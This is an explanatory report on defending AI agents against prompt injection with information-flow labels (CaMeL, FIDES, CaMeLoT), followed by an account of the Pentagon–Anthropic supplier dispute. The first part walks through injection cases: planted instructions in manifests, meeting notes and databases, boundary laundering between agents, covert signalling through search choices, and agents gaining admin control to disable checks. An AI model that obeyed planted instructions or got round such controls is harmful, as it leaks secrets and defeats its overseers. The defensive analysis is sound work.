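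A label can also list the people who may read something, which suits need-to-know access. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), one document is open to users A, B and C and another to B, C and D, so only B and C may read anything that draws on both. *APPA* (2026) uses labels of this type, and under its rules each new input can remove readers from the list but never add any.

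### Labels for trust

Secrecy labels limit what a planted instruction can leak, but they do not stop the agent from obeying it. The agent could still delete a record or send a false assessment to someone with full clearance. Agent systems therefore usually add a second label that records how trustworthy the data is. *SPA* (2026) traces this second label to a model by Kenneth Biba, in which untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

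A captured shipping manifest, for example, could carry the labels "secret" and "untrusted". Once the agent has read it, the software would let the agent keep searching but block it from deleting records or sending messages. The block would work even if nobody had detected the instruction planted in the manifest.

### Why a fixed rule matters at scale

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that determined attackers have repeatedly got past defences that rely on the model's own judgement. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails as security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent.

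GenAI.mil users ran more than 1.1 million agent sessions in under five weeks. If one session in 10,000 met a planted instruction, there would be about 110 attempts in that time. If a filter stopped 99 per cent of them, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 67 per cent. A filter that stopped 99.9 per cent would cut this to about 10 per cent over the same period, but at the same rate of use the cumulative chance would reach 67 per cent within a year.

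This arithmetic treats the attempts as independent, which flatters the filter. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again.

If a fixed rule is wrong, it will be wrong every time, but an administrator who finds the mistake can correct it once for every agent. Nobody can fix an agent's 1 per cent chance of being fooled this way.

### CaMeL

Two systems published in 2025 apply these ideas to agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the first, CaMeL. It builds on a design with two language models that Willison, a software developer, proposed in 2023. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives the retrieved documents. The quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools.

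According to Willison, the paper identifies a flaw in his design. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot change the plan, but can fool the quarantined model into returning a different address. The agent then follows the unaltered plan and sends the document to the attacker.

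CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies it. In Bob's case, the capabilities would show that the address came from the notes. If the user did not already trust the address, the interpreter could prompt them before sending anything.

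In the port task, the privileged model would write a program that searches the reports, has the quarantined model extract the ships' names, looks up those names and saves a draft. The planted line about informants would reach only the quarantined model. The program would contain no search for informants, so the agent would not run one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Data the agent reads can affect which branch of the plan it takes, but cannot add a new branch. The guarantee does not cover the content of the draft, because the manifest could still mislead the quarantined model about which day a ship arrived.

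### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built the second system, FIDES. It keeps the usual loop, in which an agent chooses each step after seeing the previous result, whereas CaMeL writes its program before it sees any data. Software around the loop labels every message, tool call and result for secrecy and trust.

When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES puts it into a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, so an agent can forward three emails without their text entering the model's context.

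When the next step depends on what an untrusted text contains, the agent can question a separate model, which has no tools, and restrict its answer to a fixed form such as yes or no. An instruction planted in the text can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry a new command. An administrator may therefore decide that a yes or no from an untrusted source is safe enough to act on, while free text is not.

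Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send information through a channel, such as an email or group chat, only if everyone on the channel is allowed to read it. If an administrator enforces only the first rule, a planted instruction cannot cause a release, but a user can still choose to send information to people who are not allowed to read it. A classified network would need both rules, because wanting to share a report does not give an analyst permission to do so.

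The secrecy guarantee has a precise definition, called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data, and let d₁ =_L d₂ mean that two versions of the data look identical to an outsider. Then:

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

For any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secrets doesn't change what the outsider can see. But the outsider might still learn something about the secrets from which sequence the agent chose.

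FIDES works with any set of labels that has a join, so it could in principle use classification levels and compartments directly. Microsoft (2026) added it to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. That version labels data only as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, which is far too coarse for a secret network.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, FIDES still hid text from the planner, but 21 attacks succeeded.

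The cost was in usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from about 84 per cent without a defence to 50 per cent with FIDES. FIDES hides data from the planner because an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules soon reads something untrusted and can then do very little, as the middle column shows. The ordinary agent did better than FIDES only in travel, where most tools did not require trusted data and GPT-4o struggled with the variables.

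The perfect score against attacks shows that the software enforces its labels, but it is little evidence that a real agency would label its data correctly. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them and marked as untrusted every field used in its attacks. An organisation would not know in advance which fields an attacker would choose.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in a re-run of its released code, which the researchers had to adapt. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. SecureClaw's developers made this comparison, and their changes to the code may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL also withstood all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks, even without policies.

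### Several agents, and plans that software checks first

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database to email its data to an outside address, then asked an orchestrating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The orchestrating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent.

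The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data.

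On the multi-CaMeL paper's own extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The Slack example shows that an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can exploit the small gap left by ordinary CaMeL. The Five Eyes agencies suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" agents, which would need the same separation of instructions from data.

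CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds a check of the whole program before the agent runs any of it. Its developers include researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so it may find a forbidden step after an hour of work. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of its possible paths. A model checker, a tool that examines every path, then tests the diagram against rules about the order of steps. For example, one rule bars an agent from isolating a computer from the network before the incident response team approves. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan.

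An agent would find out immediately if its plan included actions that a commander had not approved in advance. CaMeLoT can also reject a safe plan, because it simplifies loops and makes worst-case assumptions about them.

Experts rate this kind of work highly. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of its authors stand to gain because they work for companies that sell AI security services, including Irregular. Irregular's test environment had the open internet connection that let Claude reach real organisations.

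### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planning model. They protect it from an attacker's text, but the agents in the summer's incidents did harmful things without any such text. A planner that decides by itself to look for a way round a restriction could write that attempt into its program.

The secrecy rule helps even then, because the software checks the label of any outgoing data regardless of why the agent is trying to send it. APPA goes further and treats the model as untrusted from the start, whether a bad request results from an attack, an invented fact or poor reasoning.

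A label offers no protection if the agent can change the software that reads it. An agent with administrator control, which some agents at OpenAI gained in July, could relabel a report or switch off the checks. Tran and colleagues propose keeping the rules in a separate part of the network that agents cannot reach, and having a small program beside each agent intercept its requests. That program would need testing by people or agents skilled at breaking in.

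The tools also have to report labels accurately. If an old database returns unlabelled records, the software should treat them as having the highest label in that database. Labels cannot follow information into a model's weights, so training data needs other protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving private data out of training or restricting the model's outputs to authorised users.

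### Labels that only rise

An obvious objection is that labels can only become more restrictive as an agent reads. If the port agent reads forty reports from six compartments, its summary carries all six labels, and perhaps only the analyst may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label of an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. The software has to assume that the model used every input, because nobody can yet tell which inputs it used in a given sentence.

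Several methods can slow the rise in an agent's classification label. FIDES keeps sensitive text in variables until the agent needs it. An agency could start a fresh agent for each message and give it only the reports that the recipient may see. Costa and colleagues mention a related method, in which software looks for the inputs that shaped an answer and has the model rewrite the answer from those alone. The new answer has fewer sources, so it can carry a lower label.

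*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses "fuzzy" labels that estimate how much of each source survives in the output. These may suit a company that wants to keep its customers' details out of a report, but they suit classified work badly. An official who marks a document has to decide whether a compartment applies, and cannot decide that from an estimate that 3 per cent of a source's identity remains.

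Under American rules, officials are already supposed to mark individual paragraphs, so a search tool could return only the paragraphs an agent needs from an everyday document, each with its own label. A TOP SECRET paragraph elsewhere in the document would then not raise the label of a summary that didn't use it.

### Lost usefulness

Many offices would switch the defence off if it cut the share of tasks completed from 84 to 50 per cent. The loss is smaller with newer models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL made the strongest models only modestly less useful. Both GPT-4o and o1 are now old, so the loss today is probably smaller than the table shows.

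Better models will not remove all of these failures. Some occurred because the rules worked as intended, as when a banking task required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Software cannot allow this and also block planted instructions unless it can identify the file as trustworthy. In many intelligence tasks, one report determines where to look next, and these tasks are the hardest to plan in advance.

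An agency could apply the strict rules only to actions such as sending, deleting and changing permissions. On a secret network, an agent that runs another search because of an untrusted report does limited harm if it cannot send anything. The analyst would lose some automation at the last step, but a person should review that step anyway.

### Decisions to release information

Real work often requires sending information down to people with less access. The analyst's message is for an allied navy, whose officers will not be cleared for all the compartments it draws on, so Bell–LaPadula would block it. Somebody with the authority to release information has to make an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such exceptions are necessary but calls for a policy to authorise each one and software to keep enforcing the limits.

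This brings back the weaknesses of human approval. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as acknowledging that the system burdens users, who have to write and maintain policies and may tire of questions. People tend to approve everything when software asks them for permission all day.

The labels can at least make the officer's decision easier. An approval screen could show that a message draws on three reports, two of which the ally already holds, so that the officer has to decide only about the third. The system could also give the agent only those three reports when it writes the message, so that the text includes nothing from the other thirty-seven. The officer would still have to judge whether the text gives away an informant.

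CaMeL's policies instead need people who can write code. *SPA* observes that custom policies can set finer limits than a comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on each policy being correct and complete. For compartments, a single rule that covers every tool is easier to check. Agencies could keep custom policies for the few actions that need them.

### Covert signals

An agent can also reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose it reads whether a person is an informant, then searches one public table if they are and another if they are not. Anyone who can see the search log learns the answer. Explicit secrecy permits this because each search is harmless on its own. Explicit secrecy also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

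Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker guarantee than non-interference. Non-interference would also cover the agent's choice of steps, but it would in effect stop an agent from interacting with anything public after it had read anything secret.

Such signals leak information slowly. A name of ten random letters contains about 47 bits, so an agent that leaks one bit per search needs 47 searches to reveal it. Limiting the number of outside actions after the agent reads a secret would slow this further, and 47 unusual searches might attract attention. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether a known official is an informant. For the most sensitive compartments, an agency may therefore have to accept the strict rule, which bars the agent from producing anything for anyone outside.

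Hidden codes in the text itself are less of a worry. If a model hides a name in the first letters of a memo, the memo still carries the label of everything the model had read, so the software sends it only to people cleared to know the name.

### Wrong labels and the Pentagon's pilot

All of this depends on the original documents being labelled correctly. If 1 per cent of reports have a label that is too low, the chance that at least one of the analyst's forty does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The join gives some protection, because if one report lacks its compartment marking, the summary still gets that marking from any other source that carries it. But if the agent reads only the mislabelled report, the software will send its contents to the wrong people every time.

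Labels that are too high block useful work, and staff who are refused too often will look for workarounds. The join also misses secrets that emerge only when unclassified information is combined, because the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified. A reviewer or a list of known dangerous combinations would have to catch these. Labels also cannot stop an agent from sending an approved reader far more information than they need, which Tran and colleagues count as a failure that static rules miss.

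On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed, to help with classification labels. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small deployment is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original classification decision is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Several hundred designated officials now make these decisions.

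There is a good case for trying this. An Air Force notice from August describes outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. It also says that incorrect classifications keep data in separate stores. A single digital reference would suit information-flow control well, because software could look up the current decision instead of relying on a marking that somebody typed years ago.

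CaMeL and FIDES take the decision about who may read a document away from the model. But if a model assigned the document's label, the software would enforce any mistake in that label on every agent. An adversary could also cause such a mistake by planting text in the document that leads the model to classify its contents as harmless.

Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but might spread errors faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately released facts. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the pilot would use.

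The two types of error should be handled differently. If a model suggests a higher label, the system can apply it at once and let a person lower it later, since a label that is too high mostly causes delay. A suggestion to lower a label or remove a compartment should wait for an official, because agents could pass the contents on within minutes. With 140 million pages to review, the Pentagon will be tempted to let the model decide those cases too.

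## Losing a supplier: Claude's removal from classified systems and the June 2026 suspension

Labels and permissions control what an AI agent may do, but the agent stops working if it loses its model. In 2026 the US government twice forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. It ordered Claude off federal systems in February, and the Pentagon took more than seven months to comply. In June an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer on the same day.

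### The dispute over two uses

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies doing classified work, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and said that Claude could not yet carry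 out autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits. In April MeriTalk quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on.

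The two sides disagreed mainly about whether it was enough to require that Claude's use be lawful. If surveillance law lags behind AI, as Amodei believes, a promise to obey the law does not rule out the surveillance he fears. One can reply that Congress, not a contractor, should close such gaps. His point about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a customer should want to know when a manufacturer thinks its product cannot do a job.

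On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

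### Why two courts disagreed

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that bars or limits the use of a supplier's products on security grounds. Hegseth made this finding against Anthropic under two laws in early March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, provisionally on 26 March and finally on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but the government later dropped that claim. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing sensitive work with Mythos, which made little sense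 if they feared sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), the law in the Washington case, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that this wording does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required it.

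The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe, the government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The refusals appear to have come from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so they are weak evidence about the version on classified networks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates, though both are true of any developer.

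Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while the California injunction blocks the broader designation.

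### Moving classified work off Claude

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August. On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael said the move away from Claude was "about 90%" complete and that he expected it to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying all work on the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago".

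On 5 October the Pentagon said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave the same statement to the BBC and to MeriTalk, which published it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. By its own account, the Pentagon finished more than five weeks after the original deadline. Nobody outside the department has confirmed that it has stopped using the products.

The BBC's sources contradict Michael about Maven. Maven, which the software company Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. Several people told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven, and people familiar with the matter said the department was still using the model a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir made another model the default while some users kept Claude.

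Staff had used Claude to sort large amounts of information, identify potential targets and write one-page briefs for senior officials. Replacing it meant changing part of a working system during a war. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told the BBC that the time this took shows that such models are "not just plug and play". The change was probably less difficult technically than the delay suggests, though. Some officials worried about moving to OpenAI's tools, and one source said that employees used Claude "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Any staff who preferred Claude and expected a court to restore it would have had little reason to hurry.

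Michael says the change has gone well. He says Maven users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than either. Independent tests would be better evidence because he defends the policy, but the Pentagon has published none.

Contractors also had to find where they had used Claude. Some had built it into products they sold to the government, and others had used it to create those products. A company may not know that a tool it bought sends requests to Claude. The register of agents that the Five Eyes agencies recommend would help if it also recorded which model each agent runs on.

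### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

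The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that it revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop almost every new model, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

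The government's concern was reasonable in principle. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect give the public the restricted Mythos 5, which has the same weights. But Anthropic said no tester had found a jailbreak that broad. If Anthropic's description of the evidence is right, the directive was out of proportion to what officials had found. The government has not published its own account of the evidence.

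About 200 organisations already had access to the earlier Mythos Preview, and some of them kept it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies that did, the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Nationality seems to have mattered more than how much an organisation needed the model or how carefully it used it.

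Anthropic promised to restore access as soon as possible. By 25 July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, so at least one foreign government body had access again within about six weeks. The terms on which access returned are unclear. A defence ministry outside the United States would need to know them to help it judge how easily Washington could cut off its access again.

The two withdrawals affected customers very differently.

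| | Claude on classified systems | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended access | The president and the defence secretary | The US government, through an order to Anthropic |
| Notice | Six months | None |
| Could Anthropic switch the model off? | No | Yes |
| When use stopped | After more than seven months | The same day |

Claude stayed on classified systems in large part because Anthropic had no access to the deployed model, a point the government had at first misdescribed. A ministry that keeps the weights on its own machines is much better protected than one that sends requests to a developer's service. It would still need the legal right to run the model and staff who can repair the system without the developer. The model would also get no more updates, so running it alone is only a stopgap for some months while the ministry moves to a replacement.

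The June directive also shows the value of knowing who makes each request. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. An operator whose agent serves American and allied analysts through one shared account would have the same problem. If every request carried the analyst's identity, the operator could exclude some users and keep the agent running for the rest.

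### The NSA's use of Mythos

While the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the NSA's use was exempt from the ban.

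Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said Mythos had also been used in an authorised test, where it found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. This gives an agency a strong reason to keep the model, since an adversary with a similar model could look for the same flaws.

The exemption makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. It fits better with the narrower fear that the D.C. Circuit accepted. If Mythos refuses to look for a flaw, an engineer can reword the request or try another tool, but a refusal in a system that warns of incoming missiles could lead to deaths. An agency could sensibly allow the model for the first job and ban it from the second. The designation, however, covers Anthropic's products generally, regardless of how much harm a refusal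 would do.

Even the exemption did not guarantee the NSA continued access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some of the agency could no longer use the newer model. The company's on-site engineers can adapt a model and fix its faults, but they cannot overrule the White House. They also make the agency more dependent on the company, unless they train its staff to do the same work.

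### Why agents are harder to move than chatbots

Michael says that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes so often. The Pentagon's agreements with eight other companies address this, but a second supplier's model can't replace the first until somebody installs it, connects it and tests it on the actual task.

Switching models may be fairly quick for a chatbot. The user types the same question into another model and rewords it if necessary. One official told Vincent that other programs cannot use GenAI.mil, and that they could not build agents there or connect it to their inbox. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of more than 100,000 agents, unless the official meant something more capable than an assistant with saved instructions. Assistants that simple would be easy to move to another model.

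An agent depends on its model in many more places. In the port task, the model must name the right search tool, write dates in the format the ship database requires, and recognise an error message. The agent's developers will have adjusted the standing instructions until the old model did this dependably. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. When a search finds nothing, for example, the old model might report that to the analyst, while the new one might keep widening the search until it opens reports about other ports.

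Small differences in accuracy between models also accumulate over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the old model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If any error spoils the task, the agent succeeds in 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, of attempts. With a new model that is right 97 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 54 per cent. Someone who asked each model a single question would hardly notice the difference. Real agents can recover from some errors, which narrows the gap, but how well they recover also depends on the model.

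The safeguards need the same attention. Testers will have looked for the old model's typical mistakes, and a monitor that flags unusual behaviour will have learned what was usual for that model. After a change of model, the monitor may raise constant false alarms or miss real problems. The agent's memory may also contain notes from the old model that the new one misreads. Permissions enforced by ordinary software carry over unchanged, which is another reason to rely on them more than on the model's good behaviour.

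If Kahn is right that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, replacing the model behind hundreds of agents would probably take longer than the seven months. An agency could test this before it loses a supplier by running each important agent on its reserve model for one day every few months, using copies of past tasks, and recording what fails. It should also keep a manual method for anything that cannot wait.

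### The price of several suppliers

Each additional supplier brings engineers, contractors, credentials and software that somebody has to vet and monitor. In the April incident, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. If eight developers each sent half a dozen engineers, as Anthropic reportedly did at the NSA, the agency would have to clear and monitor 48 people.

Adding suppliers makes an agency less likely to be left without a model, but more likely to suffer a breach through one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious breach, and that these events are independent.

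| Suppliers | Chance that all are unavailable | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 15% |

On these figures, a second supplier is well worth having, but a third cuts the risk of having no model by less than one percentage point and raises the risk of a breach by about two. A breach of secrets may also do more lasting harm than a week without a model. The real probabilities are unknown and not fully independent, since one government order or one failed cloud provider could remove several models together. Still, the main benefit comes from the second supplier, provided it does not depend on the same cloud provider as the first.

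The Pentagon has other reasons for wanting more models, such as Grok's speed, and it can have many under contract without connecting each one to everything. A reserve model could be installed on the network with no access to real reports until an official activates it. Its supplier's engineers would not need access either, which would remove most of the extra risk.

### Who may refuse, and when

Having more suppliers would not settle the question that began the dispute. The "all lawful uses" clause removes a supplier's right to object, but the model can still refuse requests because of its training. OpenAI says its models keep their safety training, so they could also refuse a request in the middle of an operation. The risk that persuaded the D.C. Circuit therefore remains after Claude's removal. To reduce it, testers would have to try realistic military requests on each model, and the developer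 would have to correct any wrong refusals before anyone depends on the model.

Contracts could deal with the rest in advance. Before signing, a developer would state which uses it will not support and which it considers unreliable, and the government could then decide whether to buy the model. Neither side could end the service without a fixed period of notice and help with the move, much as Amodei offered. Hegseth could fairly object that a notice period still lets a company abandon the military in wartime. If the military had a tested reserve model, however, losing the supplier would only be an inconvenience.

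The government acted in both cases, and a contract with a developer does not bind the government that regulates it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs. A cautious programme manager therefore has to plan for an order from their own government that cuts off a supplier. Allied ministries have even less protection, because they have no say in US decisions and, as ENISA found, may get no warning. Some allies also use Maven to share intelligence, so a decision about one American supplier can change the tools they work with.
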